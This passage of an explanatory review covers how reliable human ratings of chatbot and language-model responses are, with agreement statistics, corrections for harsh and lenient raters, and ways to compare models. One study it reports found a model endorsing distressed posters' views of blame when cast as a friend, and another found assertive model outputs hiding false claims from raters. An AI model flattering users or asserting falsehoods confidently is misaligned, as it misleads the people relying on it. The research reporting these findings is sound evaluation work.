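| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | 1–5 | People rating models' interpretations | ICC, consistency | 0.49–0.55 | – |
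| *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* | Rubric levels | 2 education students, teaching answers | ICC | 0.78 or ~0.64 | ~0.88 or 0.78 |
| *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* | Ordinal | About 5 people per conversation | Reliability | 0.12–0.30 | 0.41–0.69 |
| Finch and colleagues, rater groups | 1–5 | Developers, students or crowdworkers, whole conversations | Alpha, overall quality | 0.61, 0.46, 0.29 | – |
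| Sayyad and colleagues | 1–5 | 3 contractors, 209 voice calls | Alpha | −0.15 to 0.08 | – |

If a new paper reports an ICC of 0.80 for the average of five raters, one rater's reliability is 0.80 / (5 − 4 × 0.80) = 0.44, which is ordinary for overall quality. An ICC of 0.80 for a single rater would be higher than nearly everything in the table, and the criteria or the choice of responses may explain it.

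### Whole conversations, single turns and specific behaviours

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared four ways of judging 400 conversations, averaging 30 turns each, between students and four chatbots. In the first, raters scored a whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. In the second, they scored each of the chatbot's turns on the same qualities and scale. In the third, they chose the better of two conversations. In the fourth, called ABC-Eval, they marked whether each turn showed any of 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong.

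All the raters came from a pool of 125 experienced annotators, and a second person judged 100 of the conversations so that Finch and colleagues could calculate alpha, a measure of agreement. Most behaviours had a higher alpha than most ratings or comparisons. The two kinds of rating and the comparisons were about equally reliable across the eight qualities, except that people agreed more on overall quality when they compared two conversations than when they scored a whole one.

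Training may account for some of the advantage of marking behaviours, since the paper describes practice and a screening test only for those tasks. Raters labelled three conversations, saw the correct labels with explanations, and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the third.

Finch and colleagues then tested which methods could tell the four chatbots apart. The table shows how many of the six possible pairs differed significantly (p < 0.05) on each measure, with 32 conversations per chatbot. The last column lists the closest behaviours.

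| Quality | Comparison | Whole conversation, 1–5 | Each turn, 1–5 | Specific behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 2 | 2 | Contradicts itself 5, repeats itself 3, contradicts the user 1 |
| Emotional understanding | 0 | 3 | 1 | Lacks empathy 5, shows empathy 3 |
| Engagingness | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Grammar | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 | 4 | Gets facts wrong 6, uses facts 5 |
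| Proactivity | 2 | 3 | 4 | Follows up 5, changes topic 5 |
| Relevance | 0 | 2 | 3 | Ignores the user 2, goes off topic 2 |
| Overall quality | 1 | 1 | 4 | – |

Marking factual errors distinguished all six pairs of chatbots, which no rating or comparison did. But the 16 marked behaviours distinguished only 3.3 pairs on average, barely more than the 3.25 for ratings of individual turns. Ratings of whole conversations averaged 2.25 pairs, and comparisons averaged 0.75. Marking behaviours therefore works best when the organisers know which behaviours matter.

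The methods also required different statistical tests. Each chatbot had about 480 turns in its 32 conversations, and turns from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. If the tests treated turns as independent, they overstated the sensitivity of the turn-by-turn methods.

Rating a whole conversation took 2.8 minutes, compared with 19.9 for rating every turn and 15.2 for marking the behaviours that Finch and colleagues finally kept. Including the eight minutes needed to hold the conversation, whole-conversation ratings took 10.9 minutes and turn ratings took 28. If people rated whole conversations instead of turns, they could cover about 2.6 times as many conversations in the same total time, which would recover some of the lost sensitivity. Finch and colleagues suggest that whole-conversation ratings may be the most cost-effective measure of overall quality, and they recommend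 marking behaviours as well to find particular strengths and weaknesses.

### What explains the high and low figures

Averaging raises reliability by simple arithmetic, which is why the same recommender ratings have a reliability of 0.30 for one person and 0.69 for the panel. The other explanations are less certain because few studies changed only one factor at a time.

Concrete criteria have the best support. Both the surgeons and the dental evaluators agreed more on narrow questions than on overall quality. In each study, the same raters scored the same responses on both. But neither study isolated the effect of wording, because the range of scores and the form of the question also changed.

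The pilots for ABC-Eval came closer to directly testing how the division of work affects agreement. At first, raters watched for four to nine behaviours at once, and alpha among those with graduate-level education was 0.39. With one to four behaviours per task, it rose to 0.50. This evidence is weak because the pilots used different conversations, and at most six each.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) also found more agreement on factual matters. Language professionals gave the same answer for over 95% of conversations when asked whether the chatbot had said something false or unsafe, but for only about three-quarters when asked whether it had repeated itself. However, percentage agreement tends to be higher for rare faults, because raters mostly agree that they are absent.

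These studies do not establish that specialists agree more than other raters, though specialists may be necessary for judging correctness. The pain specialists agreed closely, but the surgeons, who were also specialists, reached only 0.34 for quality. In the comparison of rater groups, the developers' higher agreement may have come from working together.

A narrow spread of quality certainly lowers the ICC and alpha, but the size of its effect in each study is mostly inferred. The lower figure for MT-Bench in the study by Li and colleagues is only a partial test, because the raters were the same but the items differed in kind as well as in spread of quality. In *MEDAL*, raters also scored how human the messages of simulated users seemed, and alpha was only 0.26 even though at least 98% of conversations got a 4 or 5 out of 5.

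In one documented case, researchers reported ratings selectively. For *TherapyGym* (2026), human raters scored therapy conversations from 0 to 6 on an established scale for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The researchers then dropped two qualities on which correlation or agreement was 0.35 or lower, giving guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques as examples. They say they did this to improve reliability and to make the scores easier for a model to learn. But such a test should surely measure whether a chatbot uses the therapy's techniques.

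The four panel ICCs in the dental study average 0.55. Dropping the criteria of overall quality and accuracy would raise the average to 0.67, even though the raters' scores would be the same.

Agreement also depends on what is compared. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, two raters filled in the same form for two transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.81 to 0.87 across its items. The calculation reasonably left out items that only called for a description. Agreement across items shows that two people complete a form in much the same way, but testing whether they can tell a good conversation from a bad one would require many conversations of varying quality.

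Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study, or to report its agreement figure, when raters disagreed. None of these studies tested whether this happens, but if it is common, typical agreement is lower than the table suggests.

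## Correcting for harsh and lenient raters and comparing models

In the first worked example on agreement, rater A averaged 6 and rater C averaged 4 on the same six responses. If A had scored only model X and C had scored only an equally good model Y, X would have led by two points only because A scores more leniently than C.

Collecting more responses would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The true gap between the models is 0, but if ratings have a standard deviation of 2, 60 responses per model give a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.7 for the gap, and 6,000 give 1.93 to 2.07. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI judges that differ in severity.

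If every rater scores every model, the ranking needs no correction. Other designs do need one.

### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. Response 1 got a 9 from A and a 7 from C, and both become +3. A z-score also divides by the rater's standard deviation, to allow for people who use more or less of the scale:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{rater's average}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

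Both methods assume that all raters received equally good responses. Suppose raters A and B are equally strict and each scores four responses. Every response from the strong model deserves an 8, and every response from the weak model a 4.

| A's responses | B's responses | A's average | B's average | Gap between models after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 strong, 2 weak | 2 strong, 2 weak | 6 | 6 | 4 |
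| 3 strong, 1 weak | 1 strong, 3 weak | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 strong | 4 weak | 8 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, the correction treats a real difference of four points as a difference in severity and erases it.

Z-scores can also magnify trivial differences. If a rater receives four similar responses and gives them 7, 7, 8 and 7, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a one-point difference becomes two standard deviations, compared with half a standard deviation for a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.

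In their simulated translation studies, Riley and colleagues found that z-scores made rankings more stable, but often only slightly if the same rater scored every system's translation of a text. The gains were larger in poorly designed studies, where translations were assigned at random or a few raters scored most of them. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because they help most when a study's organisers didn't balance the assignments.

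### Estimating severity and quality together

In the second row of the table, A and B each put the strong model four points above the weak one. A method that estimates severity and quality together can recover the full gap, while subtraction recovers only three of the four points.

*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Miller and colleagues, 2018) used a Bayesian version of this idea. In the study, 41 people had about 200 conversations with a chatbot or another person and scored each conversation as a whole from 1 to 4. The chatbot was always the same, but it chose its words in one of three ways. Greedy search takes the most likely next word at each step, while beam search and iterative beam search compare several possible sentences.

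The statistical model treats each score as the sum of the system's quality, the rater's bias and random error. It starts from the assumption that a rater's bias is probably small (an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1) and revises this as scores come in. The error also has a standard deviation of 1. If the systems' true quality were known, a rater whose *n* scores were on average *d* points too high would get an estimated bias of

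$$\frac{n}{n+1} \times d$$

If a rater scores one conversation a point too high, the method estimates their leniency at 0.5 points. After six such conversations, the estimate is 0.86. The method therefore corrects less when a rater has scored few conversations, whereas subtracting averages would attribute the full point to leniency after just one.

| | Raw average | Corrected average | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
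|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 | 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 | 0.23 |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 | 0.22 |

The two kinds of beam search swap ranks after correction, but the gap of 0.03 is far too small to be meaningful. Greedy search falls further behind beam search, from 0.11 points to 0.40. Kulikov and colleagues call greedy search significantly worse, which is a little strong for this measure, because the gap of 0.40 has an uncertainty of about 0.36 if the two estimates have independent errors.

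*Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) later used a correction of this kind on 1,516 conversations scored by 332 people. The correction's main weakness is that it treats scores as if they could take any value. A lenient rater who gives a 4 out of 4 cannot go higher, and a harsh rater can take two points off a 7 but not off a 1.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model avoids this problem by predicting the probability of each score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

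$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side compares the probability that rater *j* gives response *n* a score of *k* on criterion *i* with the probability of the next score down. The four terms on the right are:

- **θ**, the quality of the response
- **δ**, the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good scores are harder to get
- **ρ**, the severity of the rater, which is higher for harsher raters
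- **τ**, the threshold for moving up from the score below, which can differ between raters

Quality, difficulty, severity and threshold are all measured in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose a response has a quality of 2, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from 7 to 8 has a threshold of 1. For a rater of average severity (0), the log-odds of an 8 rather than a 7 are 2 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5. Since *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, an 8 is 1.65 times as likely as a 7. For a harsh rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5, so a 7 is 1.65 times as likely as an 8.

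Thresholds show which raters avoid the ends of the scale. For example, two equally severe raters might each use five bands, separated by four thresholds. The first rater's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the second's are −4, −0.5, 0.5 and 4. If quality minus difficulty and severity is 2, the first rater chooses the top band over the one below it 62% of the time, and the second only 12%. The second rater will also rarely use the bottom band.

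The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds measures this habit. It is 1.3 for the first rater and 3.3 for the second. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish interpret their results this way, although one sentence in their paper reverses the pattern.

On a 1–10 scale, each rater has nine thresholds, so 15 raters have 135. A rater who scores 60 responses uses each number only six times on average, which is too few to estimate nine thresholds well. The organisers can merge the scores into five bands or estimate one set of thresholds for all raters.

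Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a statistical model with shared thresholds to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries on a 1–5 scale. The model fitted reasonably well, but its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points. Correcting for severity does not remove a rater's other errors and tastes. Cong and colleagues used the prediction errors to find the summaries that raters scored least predictably. Organisers could do the same to choose chatbot responses for a second look.

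Like any other comparison between raters, the Rasch model requires raters to be linked through shared items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per response, with raters sharing items across groups. The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that drop this assumption or allow a rater's severity to change over time, but these need more data because they estimate more quantities.

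### A ranking that changed after correction

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had published from a study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including several models and human writers, on four 7-point scales. At least two raters had scored each of 371 summaries, so their agreement could be calculated.

| Criterion | Quadratic weighted kappa | 95% interval |
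|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.41–0.58 |
| Content coverage | 0.48 | 0.39–0.56 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 | 0.38–0.56 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.21–0.40 |

For factual accuracy, the two scores were identical in 68.5% of cases, but the kappa is only 0.50 because so many scores were 7s. The same bunching lowered agreement among the six good responses in the worked example.

Most raters were close to average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, R10, also stayed near the middle of the scale.

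T5 had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After correction for rater severity, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the new top model had ranked lower on raw averages because R10 and other severe raters scored it. They conclude that raw averages had misrepresented how the models compared.

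There are several reasons to doubt that the new ranking is better. One is that part of the change did not depend on correcting for raters. When the researchers tried a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, the leading human-feedback model still moved from third place among the models to second.

Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so their severity should have affected all the sources about equally. Correcting for it should have changed the ranking very little.

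The separate analysis of each source may explain the rest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model 19 times because they could not estimate a joint version. This allowed a rater's severity to differ between sources, which it did. If R10 scored one model low because its summaries had a fault that other raters missed, the analysis could attribute the low scores to R10's severity and raise the model's score. The paper also doesn't explain what puts the 19 sets of results on a common scale.

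Many summaries had only one rater, and no independent measure of quality exists to show which ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. It provides good evidence that the choice of analysis can change which model ranks first, but only weak evidence that human feedback produced the best summaries.

Katoch and colleagues simulated 30 models, so the true ranking was known. They tested six ways of assigning comparisons and scores, with 50 trials for each. When the assignment was unbalanced, rankings from simple averages were much less accurate than corrected rankings, even with the largest samples. This supports correction in principle, but simulated judges are likely to be biased in exactly the ways the correction allows for, and real raters may not be.

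### Scale steps out of order

The thresholds can also show that a scale has more points than raters can use. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. Most questions, such as whether the comment called for violence, had five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

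Each threshold between answers should be higher than the last, but for the questions on violence, dehumanisation and genocide, the thresholds were in no consistent order. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. The models might go straight from "neither" to "strongly agree", for example, and hardly use "agree".

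The models still agreed well on two of these questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanisation. Raters who all skip the same answer can still agree perfectly, so alpha doesn't detect this problem. However, the alphas come from a smaller set of 70 comments, so they don't describe quite the same data as the thresholds.

Human raters can have the same difficulty. The questionnaire's creators had already reduced the genocide question from five answers to two because human raters' thresholds were out of order. If people rating chatbot responses give many 6s and 8s but few 7s, the organisers should check the thresholds and consider merging scores.

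Sachdeva and Boudol also added a term for each pairing of rater and question. In 30 of 90 pairings, the model acting as rater was significantly stricter or more lenient on that question than its overall severity predicted. A similar term for each pairing of rater and category would help with a rater who is strict about poetry and lenient about arithmetic, if that rater has scored enough of both.

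### Whether one model is really better

Whether or not the scores are corrected for harsh and lenient raters, the models should first be compared on each request. For each request, the organisers average the raters' scores for each model and subtract Y's average from X's. The mean of these differences is X's lead. Because both models answered the same requests, a hard request lowers both scores, and its effect largely cancels out in the subtraction.

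Suppose X leads by 0.5 points over 60 requests, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.6. The differences then have a variance of 2 × 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 3.2, and the 95% interval is

$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{3.2}{60}}$$

or 0.05 to 0.95. If the organisers ignored the pairing, the interval would be −0.22 to 1.22, and they could not tell which model was better.

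This interval applies to the same raters scoring new requests. Other raters might prefer a different model, even after correcting for severity. If X's lead varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.6, accounting for this adds 0.36 divided by the number of raters to the variance under the square root. The table assumes that every rater scores every response and that the differences between requests still have a variance of 3.2.

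| Raters | Requests | Scores collected | 95% interval for X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 360 | −0.32 to 1.32 |
| 3 | 600 | 3,600 | −0.19 to 1.19 |
| 12 | 60 | 1,440 | −0.07 to 1.07 |
| 12 | 600 | 14,400 | 0.13 to 0.87 |

Quadrupling the number of raters narrows the interval more than increasing the number of requests tenfold. The intervals for three raters should be even wider, because three people are too few to show how much preferences vary.

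Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often ignoring these differences leads researchers to find false differences between systems. They had 60 people rate summaries on a 7-point scale, then used the ratings to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good. With three raters who each judged summaries of all 100 articles, standard tests showed a significant difference in about 40% of studies, when the rate should have been 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was about 8%.

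The bootstrap, which also gives intervals for agreement figures, can account for chance in the choice of both raters and requests if it resamples both. Each round keeps the two models' responses to a request together. A score's weight in that round is the number of times its request was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn.

*Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) recommends a confidence interval for the difference between two systems and describes the paired version, which resamples only the test items. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to resample raters and items together. No resampling method gives exactly the right variance when both raters and items vary, but this one usually makes the interval only slightly too wide. It is crude with very few raters. With three, for example, one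 round in nine draws the same rater three times.

When researchers compare many models, some differences will look significant by chance. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. Researchers can adjust for this with a method such as Holm's correction.

A ranking of models can be reliable even when raters agree little on single responses. Steen and Markert found an alpha of only 0.22 for coherence, but when they split the ratings into halves with no raters or articles in common, the five systems' averages in the two halves correlated at 0.96.

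Organisers can also check whether a ranking depends on particular raters. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines a stable ranking as one that stays the same when some raters are left out. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and Riley and colleagues warn that a method that makes rankings more repeatable could also move them away from the correct order. If one rater who strongly prefers short answers scores everything, the ranking may be very stable but suit few other people.

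### Whether scores can be averaged at all

All these averages treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Scores are ordinal, meaning their order is certain but the distances between them are not. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averaging scores can reverse a rater's real preference.

Suppose model X's two responses get a 9 and a 4, and model Y's both get a 6. X has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. But if a rater considers a 4 useless and a 6 nearly as good as a 9, so that a 4 is worth 0, a 6 is worth 7 and a 9 is worth 10, Y has the higher average, 7 to 5. Converting the ratings to z-scores doesn't fix this, because it stretches the whole scale evenly.

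Rounding can reverse a preference even if all the steps on the scale are equal. If a rater always rounds up, model X's two responses, each worth 6.1, both get 7s, while model Y's, worth 7.0 and 6.0, get a 7 and a 6. Y is better by 0.4 points on average, but X's average rating is 0.5 points higher. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that rounding can reverse a preference only when the models' true averages are less than one point apart. With many varied responses, the effect should be much smaller, since both models gain about equally from rounding. Rounding also matters less with ten points than with five, because each step is a smaller part of the scale.

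To test averages in practice, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. The workers scored each story from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected larger models to beat smaller ones, humans to beat the smallest model, and humans to tie with the largest. The percentages confirmed all five expectations, but the average scores confirmed only two.

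The result is weaker evidence against using averages than it sounds. The average scores put all four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, but two of the three gaps were not statistically significant. According to the paper, the tests had almost perfect power to detect gaps of the size observed, which is hard to reconcile with their failure to detect these two. The expected tie is also doubtful because it rests on Clark and colleagues' finding that people could not tell GPT-3's stories from human ones. Readers can prefer one story to another without knowing who wrote either.

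Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that asking directly which model is better measures how likely a preference is but not how large, so it cannot show whether an improvement is worth paying for.

A single overall score from 1 to 10 is harder to defend than an average over several criteria. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), researchers still dispute whether totals over several questions can be treated as true measurements, but largely agree that answers to a single question should not be. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) cites work by Liddell and Kruschke showing that treating ratings as true measurements can produce false differences and hide or even reverse real ones. Defenders of averages say they work well enough in practice. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) cites Norman's view that researchers can use standard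 methods on such ratings "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion", but this defence is stronger for totals than for single questions.

Ordinal regression uses only the order of the scores and, like the Rasch model, estimates the thresholds between them. It can account for differences between raters and between requests. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used it this way to compare language models.

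Ordinal analysis of ratings often leads to the same conclusion as averaging them. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated AI counselling from 1 to 5, and the ordinal analysis gave results in the same direction as the ordinary scores. One version of the counsellor was worse than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

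The organisers can also compare models without a regression by checking, for every score from 2 to 10, what share of each model's responses got at least that score. If model X's share is never lower than model Y's, X's average stays at least as high however unequal the steps between scores are, as long as a higher score is never worth less than a lower one. If X has more 9s but also more 2s, which model ranks higher depends on how much a 9 is worth and how much harm a 2 does, so readers need to see both distributions.

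## Why raters can agree and still be wrong, or disagree for good reason

Correcting for severity removes differences between raters, so it can't remove a mistake they all make. It also can't separate careless low scores from justified ones.

### Errors that raters share

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four models and by humans. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten types of error, such as a false claim, a repeated phrase or a refusal to answer a reasonable request.

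The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score and found that refusals lowered it most. False claims and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so a response could contain either and still score well. Giving these errors little weight is not necessarily a mistake, because a user may mind a refusal more than a wrong detail.

A second experiment did find mistakes. Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 new texts from five models, telling them to write some cautiously and others assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which each group found a false claim.

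| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest false claims in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' own trend could be due to chance, since their percentages imply 6 false texts out of 48 cautious ones and 14 out of 57 assertive ones. Their expectations could also have biased their ratings. But neither problem is likely to explain the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive texts.

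Majority voting explains part of it, because about four crowdworkers judged each text and an error that only one of them noticed did not count. If they noticed errors independently and raised no false alarms, the figures for assertive texts imply that each caught a little under one false claim in five.

Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few can have had time. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the median time per pair was less than three minutes.

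In the first experiment, the crowdworkers' agreement about false claims was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to AC2. Hosking and colleagues call this good agreement. Raters who all overlook the same false claim also count as agreeing, so the figure is a poor guide to how many false claims they caught.

A bad impression on one criterion can also lower ratings on others. One study included texts that answered a different request from the one shown, as an attention check. Crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but also marked more false claims and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request. Discussing each criterion in training may reduce this effect. The order of the form also matters, because people who looked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that reflected those errors more closely.

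### Whether this still happens with newer models

The models in these experiments are now very old. Newer models make fewer crude mistakes, which could make the remaining mistakes harder to notice, but the recent evidence is less direct. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated several models over three rounds and relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A wrong response can also be long, formal and full of citations.

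*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' evaluations reflect what they expected of a model more than how well it performed. However, its measure of performance, an automatic judge's scores of the work participants produced with the models, was weak for two of the three tasks. The scores correlated with the average of three blind human raters at 0.58 for image generation, but at only 0.17 for writing outreach messages and 0.16 for building acronyms.

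Some faults in reasoning may also escape most people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave higher marks for logic to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas than to several other fallacies, while slippery slopes and appeals to the majority generally got lower marks. A panel could agree closely and still miss the first two, though people may also notice them and consider them less serious.

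*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared what users like with what specialists notice. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts by people in distress in three ways: with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the responses more comforting. The model was more likely to endorse the poster's view of events and of who was to blame when answering as a friend, and more often suggested another way of seeing things when answering as a therapist.

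Ninety-four American adults rated the friend's responses 2.87 for helpfulness on average and the therapist's 2.78, on a scale from 0 to 4. When asked directly about endorsement, a majority of about three lay raters spotted only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

The lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement (ICC 0.08), so their ratings are weak evidence that the public shares a blind spot that experts do not. The experts' kappa was only 0.40, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The lay average also agreed with the expert average at 0.41, though averages agree more easily than single scores do.

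Endorsement isn't always a fault either. Chi and colleagues note that it can be right when someone has been treated unfairly. The study is better evidence that nearly equal helpfulness scores can hide a difference in behaviour that developers would want to know about.

### Agreement within one team

Two groups of raters can each agree among themselves and still disagree with each other. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) cites SummEval, a 2021 set of rated news summaries. Crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well, but the two groups' scores were uncorrelated. Agreement figures alone could not have shown which group to believe.

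Lee and colleagues had six pairs of researchers score the same chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. All the pairs started from the same one-line definitions of these criteria. Each pair scored 50 replies, discussed their differences for 30 minutes and tried again, aiming for an average linear weighted kappa of 0.7.

Only two of the six pairs of raters reached an agreement of 0.7. Those two rescored the same 50 replies after each discussion until they reached it, which makes agreement easier because people remember what they discussed. The other four pairs scored new replies each round and had not reached 0.7 after five rounds.

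Through discussion, the pairs of raters developed their own scoring rules. Pair 1 scored information content by how specific a reply was, while pair 2 counted sentences and checked whether the information was valid. Pairs 3 and 6 judged how human a reply sounded without looking at the conversation, so a reply that merely copied the previous speaker could score high, whereas pairs 4 and 5 marked such replies down.

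Each pair then wrote guidelines for crowdworkers, who had to pass a test of agreement with the researchers before scoring the main set of 400 replies. The table gives their agreement (Cohen's kappa) for the four pairs that worked without repeats, and GPT-3's average scores in each pair's ratings. The ranks are out of ten sources of replies, including humans.

| | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
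|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd agreement: appropriateness | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Crowd agreement: information | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Crowd agreement: humanlikeness | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3: appropriateness (rank) | 4.75 (1st) | 4.54 (1st) | 4.49 (1st) | 4.56 (1st) |
| GPT-3: information (rank) | 2.77 (joint last) | 4.31 (1st) | 4.20 (4th) | 2.56 (9th) |

GPT-3 scored highest for appropriateness in all four sets of ratings, but its rank for information content ranged from first to joint last, depending on the pair of raters. Pairs 3 and 6 counted the new information in the reply itself, so a short, sensible answer scored low. Pairs 4 and 5 gave any relevant reply at least a 3. Both criteria are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the heading "information content" could not tell which one a pair used.

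Pair 4's guidelines produced the highest crowd agreement, but they seem to have measured much the same thing three times. To get a 5 for humanlikeness, a reply had to make sense, relate to the conversation and not repeat it, which is close to a definition of appropriateness. The three averages were 4.54, 4.31 and 4.53 for GPT-3, and 3.24, 2.94 and 3.13 for DialoGPT, a weaker model. Raters may have agreed more because the guidelines replaced two difficult questions with an easier one.

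The evidence for divergence is stronger for some qualities than others. Among crowdworkers using the guidelines of pairs 1 and 2, kappa for humanlikeness was 0.19 and 0.30 within the groups and 0.09 between them. For information content, kappa was 0.13 between the groups, but it was also low within them, at 0.09 and 0.20. Agreement was highest for appropriateness, at 0.37 and 0.58 within the groups and 0.37 between them.

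### Clearer rubrics and closer agreement between models

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a related problem with five automatic judges. They split each rubric into clauses and identified those the judges disagreed on most. A model then rewrote those clauses for clarity, without seeing any human scores.

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, but did not detectably change their agreement with the experts (a difference of −0.007 in Kendall's tau, interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely affected agreement between the judges. It led to slightly better agreement with the experts than rewriting the disputed clauses did (0.516 against 0.494), though that difference could be chance. On two other tests, including HealthBench, the rewriting had no effect that met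 the researchers' criteria.

One likely reason is that an unclear clause has several possible meanings, and the model rewriting it had no information about which one the human experts meant. The rewrite could make all the judges adopt the same wrong meaning.

Clarifying a rubric may still help human raters. Han and Kim recruited none, and organisers who wrote a rubric can explain what they meant. The danger is greater when raters settle an unclear clause among themselves by choosing whatever is easiest to agree on. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. For human raters, the equivalent is to ask the person who needs the scores what the clause should mean.

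In a preliminary check in the same study, two judges from different companies made the same error. They passed a response that consisted only of follow-up questions to the user, although under the HealthBench criterion they were applying, any response that asks such questions should fail. One of the judges had correctly explained that the response should fail. People also make mistakes with criteria that reward the absence of something, so "answers without asking for more information" is safer wording than a list of reasons to fail.

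### Disagreement about values

In *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021) had seven people judge 1,290 replies to toxic messages. Three raters were in the United States, three in Europe and one in Asia. The replies came from films, Twitter and Reddit rather than chatbots. Raters scored a reply 1 if it defused the situation or if a company's chatbot could safely use it, 0 if it might suit a less restricted chatbot, and −1 if it was bad.

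Fleiss' kappa was 0.1, and all seven raters gave the same label to only 19 replies. After discussing the results, the researchers attributed the low agreement to cultural differences in judging questions such as whether a particular swear word makes a message toxic and whether a reply is usable.

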